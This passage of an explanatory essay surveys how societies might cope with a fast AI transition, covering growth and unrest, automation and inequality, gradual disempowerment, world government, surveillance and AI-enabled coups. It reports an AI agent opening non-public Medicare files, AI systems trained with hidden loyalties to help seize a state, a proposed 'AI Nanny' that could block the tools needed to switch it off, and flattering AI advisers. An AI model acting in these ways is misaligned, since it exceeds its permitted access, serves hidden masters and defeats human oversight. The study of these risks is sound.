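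A hundred hours is about four days. A government could declare an emergency in that time, but it could hardly write a sensible law about something it had never seen, so it would have to rely on safeguards already in place. Chan and colleagues calculate a softer takeoff, with AI progress taking about 17 months to become ten times faster in their central case. That is still less time than many laws and most treaties take.

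When change comes in small steps, people may never agree that anything unusual has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. They also suggest starting an intelligence explosion earlier so that it lasts longer. Better algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, which would lower the peak speed. But starting earlier would give governments less time to prepare.

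### Does rapid growth cause unrest?

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, the economist Mancur Olson (1963) argued that fast economic growth is destabilising, at a time when many American officials believed that growth made poor countries peaceful. He thought that fast growth breaks up the families, castes and guilds that hold a society together. In his view, people who have suddenly become rich want political power and status to match their wealth, while those who have lost their place resent it. Growth also draws people into cities, where it is easier to spread new ideas and organise protests.

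Olson added that rapid growth can make most people poorer for a time. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), which looks back at his article of the same title, gives three reasons: investment leaves less to consume, prices often rise faster than wages, and a few people may receive most of the gains. For example, if a burst of growth changes five households' incomes from 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 to 7, 8, 9, 14 and 22, the average rises from 10 to 12, but three households are worse off.

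His examples included Russia under the last tsars, Cuba before Castro's revolution, and Czechoslovakia between the world wars, which had the strongest economic record in central Europe and the highest Communist vote in free elections. Some of his evidence was poor, such as a rise in the Communist vote in Czechoslovakia during the 1950s, when the Communists controlled the elections. But he never claimed that growth alone explains unrest, and The American Interest judges his general argument "at least half right".

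In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued more broadly that disorder follows when cities, schools and mass media bring new groups with new demands into politics faster than a country can build parties, courts and a civil service able to deal with them. He cited an estimate that the main measures of this social change moved by about 0.1% a year in the modernising countries of the nineteenth century and about 1% a year in those of the twentieth, a tenfold speed-up, as in the compressed century. The twentieth-century group was violent. The US Department of Defense counted 34 insurgencies, revolts and wars in 1958 and 57 in 1965. However, colonial empires were breaking up and the Cold War was at its height, so speed was only one possible cause.

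Huntington also compared 67 countries and found that political instability tended to be higher where schooling, literacy, city living and similar things were changing faster. A combined measure of how fast they were changing had a correlation of about 0.65 with instability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. But across 53 countries, those with faster economic growth tended to have less internal violence, with a correlation of −0.43.

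He suggested that education and mass media raise people's hopes, while economic growth helps satisfy them. In 1960, by one estimate, Seoul's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and students were the main source of South Korea's unrest in the early 1960s. Countries that had already modernized were calmer. In one set of figures, 22 of the 23 countries where 25% to 60% of people could read were unstable, compared with five of the 23 where more than 90% could.

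These correlations don't show what caused what, because violence ruins businesses and peaceful countries may grow faster because they are peaceful. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti avoided this problem by studying rainfall in 41 African countries. Drought reduces farm incomes, and a civil war can't cause a drought. They found that when economic growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of civil conflict the next year rose by about half. The economist Antonio Ciccone later objected that the result depends on how one measures changes in rainfall.

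Rising incomes can cause violence too. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found in 2013 that violence rose in Colombia's coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, and in its oil-producing areas when oil prices rose. Coffee farming employs many people, so the fall in prices lowered wages and made joining an armed group more attractive. Oil production employs few people but brings in money that armed groups can seize.

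Rapid growth has been calmest where the rules were settled. The American Interest argues that growth in Victorian Britain was peaceful because people understood the rules of politics and trade, and that very fast growth steadied West Germany and Japan after 1945, under new rules imposed by the Allies. Germany was also growing fast before 1914, but its leaders wanted a larger place in the world and met resistance. Growth that suddenly stops can be particularly dangerous. In his 2006 foreword to Huntington's book, Francis Fukuyama gives the example of Indonesia, where the financial crisis of 1997–98 destabilised President Suharto's government after years of rising expectations.

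MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes. A sixfold rise, closer to what the past century brought, would take growth of about 20% a year if it happened in ten years. Only doubling them in that time would take about 7% a year, which is slower than Japan grew in the 1960s. But Japan was mostly adopting cars, factories and appliances that other countries already knew how to regulate. In a technology explosion, governments would have no earlier example to copy.

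### Twelve weeks to tell a government

Institutions can already be slow to learn that something has gone wrong. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

More than six weeks passed before the company knew, and at least ten more days before the government did. A faster government could not have shortened either delay, because officials can't respond to something they haven't heard about. Better monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened the first delay, and a legal deadline for reporting might have shortened the second. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator after it discovers a breach of personal data.

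The Australian government took 84 days to learn what an AI model had done. In that time, at the pace of progress that Chan and colleagues report, the best models could become able to handle tasks almost twice as long. If progress were ten times faster, 84 days would bring as much progress as more than two years do now.

One case doesn't show how long such delays usually last, and the attack on Hugging Face a month later came to light within days.

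### Faster thinking and faster government

Vinge hoped that raising human intelligence with computers or biology would help people cope. This might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep pace as events sped up and give them some control. The internet would also let very many thoughtful people watch what was happening and offer advice. Gannis worried about giving more power to minds shaped by evolution. The plan's other main weakness is that cleverer people would still have to persuade others, hold votes and wait for the results of experiments.

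MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in AI advisers, which could forecast the effects of a policy, check claims and arguments, or help rivals find an agreement. In one experiment they cite, a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for a couple of months. Yet when they wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change the rules that limit access, arrange secure access to future models and train staff before a crisis.

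AI advice speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a new regulation takes two years, with 18 months for research and drafting and six for public consultation and votes. If AI did the research and drafting instantly, the regulation would still take six months, so the process would be only four times faster. Cutting the consultation would save more time, but outsiders would lose the chance to point out mistakes.

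Leaders may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already listen to impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty or shared beliefs. An AI adviser that flatters its user would make this worse. Some dangers may arrive before AI is good enough to help with them, and people who had used AI to seize power would have no reason to seek its advice on giving up that power.

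Governments can act quickly when they have to. In 2008 the United States Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But the Treasury and the central bank already existed, and their staff had studied earlier banking crises. In an emergency caused by a new technology, governments might have no existing agency to handle it and no earlier cases to study.

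### Adapting without a plan

Perhaps nobody needs to keep up with everything. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the writer Virginia Postrel argued that societies adapt best when many people are free to try things, copy what works and drop what doesn't. Each person needs to understand only a small part of the change. On this view, it matters less if the central government is slow, and a government that tried to control the future would probably do more harm than good.

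This kind of adaptation needs stable conditions. Postrel herself wanted people to be able to make lasting commitments that courts will enforce. People keep agreements partly because they expect to deal with each other again, and rapid change weakens that expectation. Suppose two firms each earn 3 a year if they cooperate and 1 a year if they don't. A firm that cheats its partner earns 5 once and 1 a year after that. Cooperating earns more over time if the arrangement has more than a 50% chance of surviving each year. If new technology has a 10% chance of making the arrangement worthless in any year, the chance of survival is 90%, and both firms stay honest. If technology moves ten times faster, that chance drops to about 35%, and a firm can expect to earn more by cheating.

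If the firms also dealt with each other ten times as often, the chance of surviving until the next deal would return to 90%. So markets run by fast AI systems might keep up, while people and the institutions they run would still have trouble. How quickly people adjust also depends on the type of change. They can adjust quickly to more houses or cheaper electricity, because these alter life in fairly predictable ways. When a technology changes many parts of life at once, people have much less basis for predicting its effects.

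Samuel Hammond, in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests that a society could change abruptly even if technology spreads gradually. He compares an intelligence explosion to water freezing, where ice forms at scattered points and spreads until all the water has changed state. AI would similarly spread through many local uses and connect people's actions in new ways, until society settled into a form that nobody had intended. Hammond expects these indirect effects to matter more in the long run than direct dangers such as new diseases. His examples are the printing press, which helped bring about the Reformation, and the Arab Spring of 2011, when social networks helped spread outrage through countries that had seemed quiet.

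The comparison shows why a long calm is weak evidence of safety, but we can't use it to predict when a society will change. Water freezes at a known temperature, but nobody knows of a similar threshold for governments. Hammond accepts that people may still be able to influence what follows, and the Arab Spring is evidence for this. In 2006 Fukuyama remarked on how stable the Arab world seemed, with long-serving rulers in Morocco, Jordan, Syria, Egypt and Libya handing power to their sons or preparing to. Five years later, revolts removed the rulers of Egypt and Libya and led to civil war in Syria. The kings of Morocco and Jordan faced protests too, but offered constitutional reforms and stayed in power.

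## Would unequal gains cause disorder?

Olson warned that a burst of growth can enrich a few people and leave most others worse off. Joseph Ting, an Australian medical researcher, put this worry to Kurzweil in an exchange of letters, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014). He feared that enhanced people would outdo, outlive and perhaps exploit those who could not afford enhancement. Kurzweil gave the usual transhumanist answer, that new technology starts out expensive and soon becomes cheap. He said the price of information technology falls by about 50% a year. At that rate, a device that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Fifteen years before the exchange, only the wealthy could afford a mobile phone, and by 2014 the world had about six billion of them.

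Ting accepted the point about phones but said a gap in quality remains, since an average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa gets a much worse phone than the latest iPhone. He expected the same gap in enhancements, because sellers charge what the super-rich will pay for the best ones.

A ten-year wait for greater intelligence could do much more lasting harm than the same wait for a good phone, which does little. The first people to get greater intelligence could use the time to take the best jobs, buy companies and influence the law, and cheap enhancement later would not undo those gains. Kurzweil's figure also leaves out land and nursing care, which have not become cheaper in the same way.

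Bostrom (1998) used the falling-price argument sixteen years before Kurzweil's letter, in a draft for the *FAQ*. In the finished version, he concedes that the rich might get intelligence-raising treatments first, become cleverer and so make even more money. He thinks a ban would be the wrong response and instead recommends progressive taxes and public services. He also suggests that social security could cover genetic enhancement. Growth makes more wealth available to share, but he accepts that it doesn't settle how much to redistribute.

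In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes argued that democratic governments should regulate enhancement for safety and make it available to everyone. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024) places him on the left of the transhumanist movement, opposite a libertarian wing that stresses each person's right to upgrade themselves. Hughes's answer is more complete than Kurzweil's, but it depends on governments being willing to share the gains and able to tax them.

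### Would abundance make people cooperate?

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, argues that great abundance would weaken the motive to fight over shares of wealth. His argument in AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* starts from the common assumption that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth about as much to them as the last.

Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its resources equally. They can split future growth equally, or one can try to seize 90% of everything. If the attempt fails, the resulting war destroys the growth and leaves the attacker with what it had at the start. If resources will grow by 50%, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 41%. If they will grow 1,000-fold, the chance must be above 92%, because an equal split would double each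 country's resources almost ten times, and a successful seizure would add less than one more doubling.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, growth makes war more tempting because the winner takes over a prize that keeps growing. Drexler's argument holds only if the attacker would lose that growth by going to war. The attacker would probably lose it in a nuclear war, but might keep it after a quick strike that disarmed a rival. The argument also requires that leaders expect the abundance. Drexler points out that making one decision about a vast expansion differs from making a series of small decisions. A government that looks only at next year's growth would still have reason to fight over its share.

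Some things stay scarce however much factories produce. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal of the University of Bergen studies goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, and conflicts over them. Examples include unspoilt nature, city housing, attractive jobs and high status. *The Mirage of Abundance*, an article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Drexler partly agrees. He thinks abundance would make disputes over status easier to bear, since even people near the bottom could live well, but concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

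People in stable countries usually compete for scarce goods such as houses and jobs without killing anyone. Competition for control of the government is more dangerous, because whoever wins can decide who gets those goods.

### If machines replace workers

People need an income to buy even cheap things, and most get theirs from work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain how automation could take that income away. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

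Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two. As the rich accumulated more equipment, each piece earned less and wages rose. The share of income going to capital in developed countries therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%. Machines that could do every job would end this effect, because an extra robot needs no worker to be useful.

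Suppose workers in an economy earn 60 in wages and owners of capital earn 40. Robots then become able to do all the work, and income from capital grows by 20% a year. Wages stay at 60 because no employer will pay a person more than a robot costs.

| Year | Wages | Income from capital | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 60 | 248 | about 20% |
| 20 | 60 | 1,534 | about 4% |

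Workers are no poorer at the end of this example, although they would be if robots became cheaper and wages fell to match. Sharing the gains would also be easily affordable, since a 5% tax on capital income in year 20 would raise 77, more than everyone's wages combined.

Without such a tax, incomes would come to depend on who owns what. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of what it could reach under full automation.

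Inequality could then keep growing, and faster growth would speed it up. If two equal fortunes earn 5% and 6% a year, the second takes about 73 years to become twice the size of the first. At 50% and 60%, it takes less than 11 years. Ambitious people could no longer catch up by starting a business, because AI would do that work too. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes this prospect as permanent, stagnant inequality.

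Trammell and Patel would tax capital heavily, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Full automation would remove one objection to such a tax, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But owners can put new investment in whichever country taxes it least. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. If returns are 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much in the second country as in the first after about a decade. If returns are 100%, that takes a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would have to be global.

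Their forecast depends on several assumptions. Zvi lists them in *Dos Capital* and finds the combination hard to believe. For example, machines must replace all labour while the world stays stable enough for families to pass on their fortunes. The economist Brian Albrecht complains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* (2026) that the argument is hard to keep track of because it combines so many parts, from how fast equipment wears out to who really pays a tax.

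Some work may also survive because customers want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce*, Imas cites Starbucks, which is reducing automation and hiring more baristas for each café because hospitality keeps customers there. Such demand could stop labour's share of income from falling to zero. But if only the owners of capital had much money to spend, most of these jobs would consist of serving them.

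People might also enhance themselves to compete with machines, but Thomas doubts that they would be free to refuse. He argues that transhumanists treat technology as a neutral tool and give too little attention to the capitalism that shapes it. He describes a "transcendent conformity" in which people have to upgrade themselves to stay competitive, even though enhancement was supposed to liberate them. If ten people compete for one job and all take a drug to improve their chances, nine still don't get the job, and all ten have paid for the drug.

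Bostrom's *FAQ* anticipates part of this criticism. It distinguishes enhancements that are good in themselves, such as better health, from those that help one person only at the expense of others, and it recommends less emphasis on the second kind. But employers have no obvious reason to respect that distinction. The public provision Hughes proposes would spread the cost of enhancement but would not remove the pressure to enhance.

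### States that no longer need their citizens

A government could tax the owners of machines and support everyone else, but it may have little reason to. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the future with countries that rely on oil or minerals for revenue. A government that relies on taxing wages gains from good schools, roads and courts because they help its citizens earn more, but one that relies on oil gains much less from them. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, the governments of rich countries would also have less reason to invest in their citizens. Company taxes supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

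Countries with such income have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 a person in the two decades to 2014, under autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway did better than either. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

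The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had to fight an armed rebellion in Dhofar province early in his rule. On this account, the possibility of disorder protected ordinary people who had little economic power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI would remove that protection. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would not refuse, so they could also help someone seize the state, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Competition would push governments and companies to replace people even if nobody wanted to harm them. The paper describes a mild outcome, in which people live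 well but have little influence, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

If this is right, a fully automated state might see very little unrest, because revolt would be hopeless. The years before full automation would be more dangerous, because citizens would still be strong enough to strike or rebel but would expect to lose that power. Rulers could not credibly promise to look after them later, which is Fearon's commitment problem within a single country. The obvious remedy is to give people something hard to take back, such as shares in the machines, while they can still demand it.

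Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that real power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that societies could deliberately keep some of this power widely spread. They compare this to people going to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. The solution is uncomfortable because Joy feared the same power in many hands. People would need enough of it to make rulers listen, but not so much that one angry person could kill millions.

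*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Unrest could interrupt that progress. Workers who lost their jobs could vote for limits on AI or block new data centres, and they would have the most power to do so early on.

### Does inequality cause violence?

Research on civil war only partly supports the fear that unequal gains would lead to fighting. Two influential studies from the early 2000s, one by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and the other by James Fearon and David Laitin, found no reliable link between income inequality among individuals and the outbreak of civil war. But many of the countries that had wars lacked good income surveys, so the studies could have missed a modest effect.

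The results are stronger for inequality between groups. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of economic output in each area. They reported in 2011 that groups much poorer or much richer than their country's average were more likely to fight than groups near the average. In 2010, Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min had found that groups excluded from government were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power.

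An example shows how the first studies could miss this. In each of two countries, half the people earn 2 and half earn 10, so their Gini coefficients are identical. In the first country, each of the two ethnic groups is half rich and half poor, while in the second, one group is all rich and the other all poor. The poor in the second country already share leaders, neighbourhoods and a complaint against the same people, which makes a rebellion much easier to organise.

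The effect of automation on violence may therefore depend on whether the losers already form a group. On this evidence, a fall in labour's share of income that hurt workers everywhere would be less dangerous than one that enriched a single region or ethnic group. Enhancement could also create a new division, between enhanced and unenhanced people. The finding about lost power is particularly relevant to a rapid transition, in which groups could lose their position within a few years. It also suggests that welfare payments alone might not keep the peace if recipients had no say in government.

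Cederman's evidence comes from ethnic groups, often in countries with weak governments, and it may not apply to office workers who lose their jobs in a rich democracy, where civil wars are rare. Inequality between individuals may still increase violent crime there. Pablo Fajnzylber, Daniel Lederman and Norman Loayza found in 2002 that countries with more unequal incomes tended to have more homicides and robberies. They argued that inequality was a cause, which is harder to establish because unequal countries also differ from more equal ones in their police, courts and drug trades.

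The Lifeboat Foundation, which promotes protection against existential risks, reposted an article featuring Goertzel that warns that global inequality and advanced technology could together produce a catastrophe. The civil war studies can't test this, because rebels have so far needed an army. If a small group could do enormous harm, a grievance shared by only a few people could be dangerous.

### Young workers in 2026

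So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment, but it may have made it harder for some young people to start a career. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers, and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among graduates.

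Both findings can be true. Suppose 20 of every 100 young graduates would normally work in the most exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, about four of the 20 miss out on one. If three of those four find other work, unemployment among young graduates rises by only one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in the economy. The three may earn less than they expected, but unemployment figures would not show that.

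The gap may have causes other than AI. Companies in the most exposed industries, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose. A gap confined to beginners would appear if AI replaced routine work first, but also if employers responded to uncertainty by hiring fewer people while keeping their existing staff.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be far smaller than the surplus of law graduates in Seoul around the time of South Korea's student unrest in the early 1960s. But both affect young, educated people in cities who had good reason to expect a career. Such people are easier to organise than scattered workers who lose their jobs one at a time.

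## Would stronger global government prevent the harm or become one?

Powerful states can break their promises because no court can hold them to account, and police can't stop everyone who wants to kill. If faster technology makes both weaknesses more dangerous, one answer is a central power strong enough to remove them. Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no one can overthrow.

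*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine as possible forms of a singleton. Even a moral code could count, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A singleton could leave most decisions to the people inside it, as a liberal democracy does.

A stronger global government would remove the danger of conflict between the highest powers, because it could enforce the promises that rival states in Fearon's model can't make credible. It could also end arms races and stop a group with an early lead in AI from taking everything. To do this, it would have to be strong enough to defeat any challenger. Bostrom notes that even a world government would not be enough if independent space colonies were within reach.

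Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to the long trend from small bands to nation states and international bodies, and to the League of Nations and the United Nations, each founded after a world war. But empires have also broken up into smaller states, which is the main reason the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today.

### Bostrom's two remedies

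In his later work on "black ball" inventions, Bostrom proposed two more specific remedies. One is preventive policing reliable enough to catch almost anyone planning an attack before they can carry it out. It is meant for weapons so easy to make that a few people could use them to devastate civilisation.

He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of danger. When it finds something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

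Paying for a global policing system may be easier than making it accurate enough. Suppose one person in ten million tries to cause mass destruction each year. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 attempts. For a 90% chance of a year without a success, the police would have to stop about 99.99% of them. If the system also wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000 each year, that would be 800,000 people, or 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

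The other remedy is effective global governance, which would stop states from using such weapons against each other. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep some weapons itself in case a state cheated. Better policing within each country wouldn't prevent such attacks and could even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

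An engineered disease would require both remedies. If a single release could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it refused out of respect for privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

He also argues that waiting for a clear threat may be too late, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that somebody activates it. One safeguard would be a design that works only when several independent bodies give permission. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in favour of both remedies, but doesn't claim that their benefits outweigh their dangers overall.

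### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that would protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to bring about a good Singularity. He developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, and also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would block technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them, and listen to people who thought it had misunderstood its goals. It would not change those goals or quickly make itself more intelligent. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

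This would deal with both attacks by small groups and a reckless race to build superintelligence. Goertzel bases his case on the assumptions that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that humans will be unable to keep watch themselves. He also assumes that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about a full Singularity.

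Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the last assumption. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel answers that the hardest of these problems is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, and the Nanny would not redesign itself.

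That answer solves only one problem. The builders would still have to state the goals correctly and check that the machine had adopted them. Goertzel describes the Nanny as only mildly superhuman but suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which would make it hard to supervise. The instruction to block threatening technologies could lead it to block the tools people would need to switch it off, and nobody could force it to give up control after 200 years. Goertzel accepts that its goals might go wrong but argues that the plan only has to be safer than the alternatives.

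The Nanny would also require either much closer cooperation between the great powers or one party installing it without asking anyone else. If rivals learned that one party planned to do this, they would have a very strong reason to attack first.

### Control that fails, and control that lasts

In his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, More claimed that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail to achieve its purpose. He left the argument for another time, but the policing example shows how the claim could be true. Suppose a perfect surveillance system takes away the privacy of 95% of humanity. If would-be attackers are spread evenly, 40 of the 800 attempts each year still come from places it doesn't cover, so civilisation is still in danger.

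The argument is weaker if each attack would kill thousands instead of billions, because preventing most attacks would then save many lives. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, instead doubts that technology is making mass destruction so easy, and he warns against relying too much on governance.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a totalitarian government, one that tries to direct every part of life, could succeed. In a 2005 Econlib preview of his work, he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed plans for succession as the usual causes of collapse.

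A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Bostrom adds that a badly run country today may lose people and trade to better ones, and that its citizens can see how others live. A bad world government would face none of these pressures. Suppose each of ten countries independently has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, while a single world government with the same odds would have a 10% chance of putting everyone under tyranny at once. The average number of people living under tyranny is the same in both cases, but with ten countries, those people would probably have somewhere to escape to.

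On Econlib (2008), Caplan put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. In the full chapter, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remains. These are guesses, and a rough calculation by 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. But the gap between Caplan's two conditional figures reflects his argument that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could create a greater one.

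### Coups with very few people

A permanent tyranny could start in a single state rather than as a world government. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Institutions might replace their staff with AI workers that obey one leader instead of the law. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve its owner. Or a few officials might keep the best AI for weapons, strategy and cyber-attacks to themselves. *AI-enabled coups* names the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

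Coups have needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or talk. In August 1991, the attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of betraying it, the chance that nobody betrays it is about one in 23,000. If machines reduce the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90%.

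Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to check their systems for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best models with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that one corrupted model could not control them all. Sharing makes a coup harder, but it also gives more people access to powerful AI, which is what Joy feared. Giving courts, legislatures and rival agencies access to the models would be less risky than publishing them.

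### Why a regime might never end

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how a regime could become permanent. Its human supporters may lose faith or die, but an AI system's values can be stored and copied exactly. They compare this to how constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries. They add that people might alter their own beliefs, or their children's, so that nobody wanted to change the system. A world government's constitution could last extremely long even if its founders meant well.

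A government with a 2% chance of falling each year would probably be gone within 35 years. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 600 million. For an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%. Reliable robot soldiers, complete surveillance and leaders who don't age might lower the risk that far, but no one has tested them together, and the government's own AI might turn against it.

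Such a regime could preside over great harm with very little disorder. North Korea has had no successful revolt since it was founded, yet a famine there in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. A world tyranny might not kill many people, and could keep them fed and safe while denying them any say in how they lived. Judged by war statistics alone, it would look like a great success. Bostrom counts such an outcome as an existential risk, even if nobody dies.

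The case for stronger control therefore depends on how bad a permanent tyranny would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose a world authority would cut the chance of a civilisation-ending attack from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of a permanent tyranny from 1% to 6%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is worth having, because the total risk falls from 11% to 8%. If tyranny is twice as bad, the authority would do more harm than good on average. Caplan has suggested that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Many people would disagree, but they could still reject the authority if they expected it to increase the risk of tyranny by more than this.

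### Protection without a single ruler

The physicist and novelist David Brin looked for a way to have surveillance without tyranny in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. Only the police see the pictures in the first city, while any citizen of the second can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Goertzel cited the book as evidence that the Nanny's surveillance would be feasible, but Brin was more concerned with who gets to watch.

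Mutual transparency would make it harder for officials to abuse power and for plotters to work in secret. It requires people in power to accept being watched and citizens to be able to act on what they see. For example, watching a dictator give orders to a robot army would not stop the army. Full openness would also be dangerous in biology, because a camera in a laboratory could show everyone how to make a weapon.

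Hanson would rely on law rather than surveillance. He sees conflict between humans and much more capable machines as a version of an old conflict between generations. Retired people are often weaker than workers, but they usually keep their savings, because workers rely on the same laws to protect their own property and expect to retire too. If humans held property and contracts under laws that machines also needed, the machines would have a reason to leave humans alone. Hanson thinks this is safer and more practical than trying to prove that every future machine will share human values.

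Hanson's argument depends on the strong needing the same laws as the weak. The United States protected its own citizens' property but broke many treaties with Native American nations, because it could take their land without threatening that property. Machines might similarly protect their own property while taking humans'. The law would also do little for people who owned nothing, and a singleton with no rivals would not need it. Hanson accepts that his approach could fail in some cases.

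A third possibility is for states to remain independent but use technology to enforce agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine countries building automated armies that can't break a treaty, and letting other countries verify this. AI negotiators could examine each side's secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. Both sides would still need a way to confirm that the machines had no hidden instructions, and an unbreakable treaty could stay in force long after both sides came to regret it.

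### Government in late 2026

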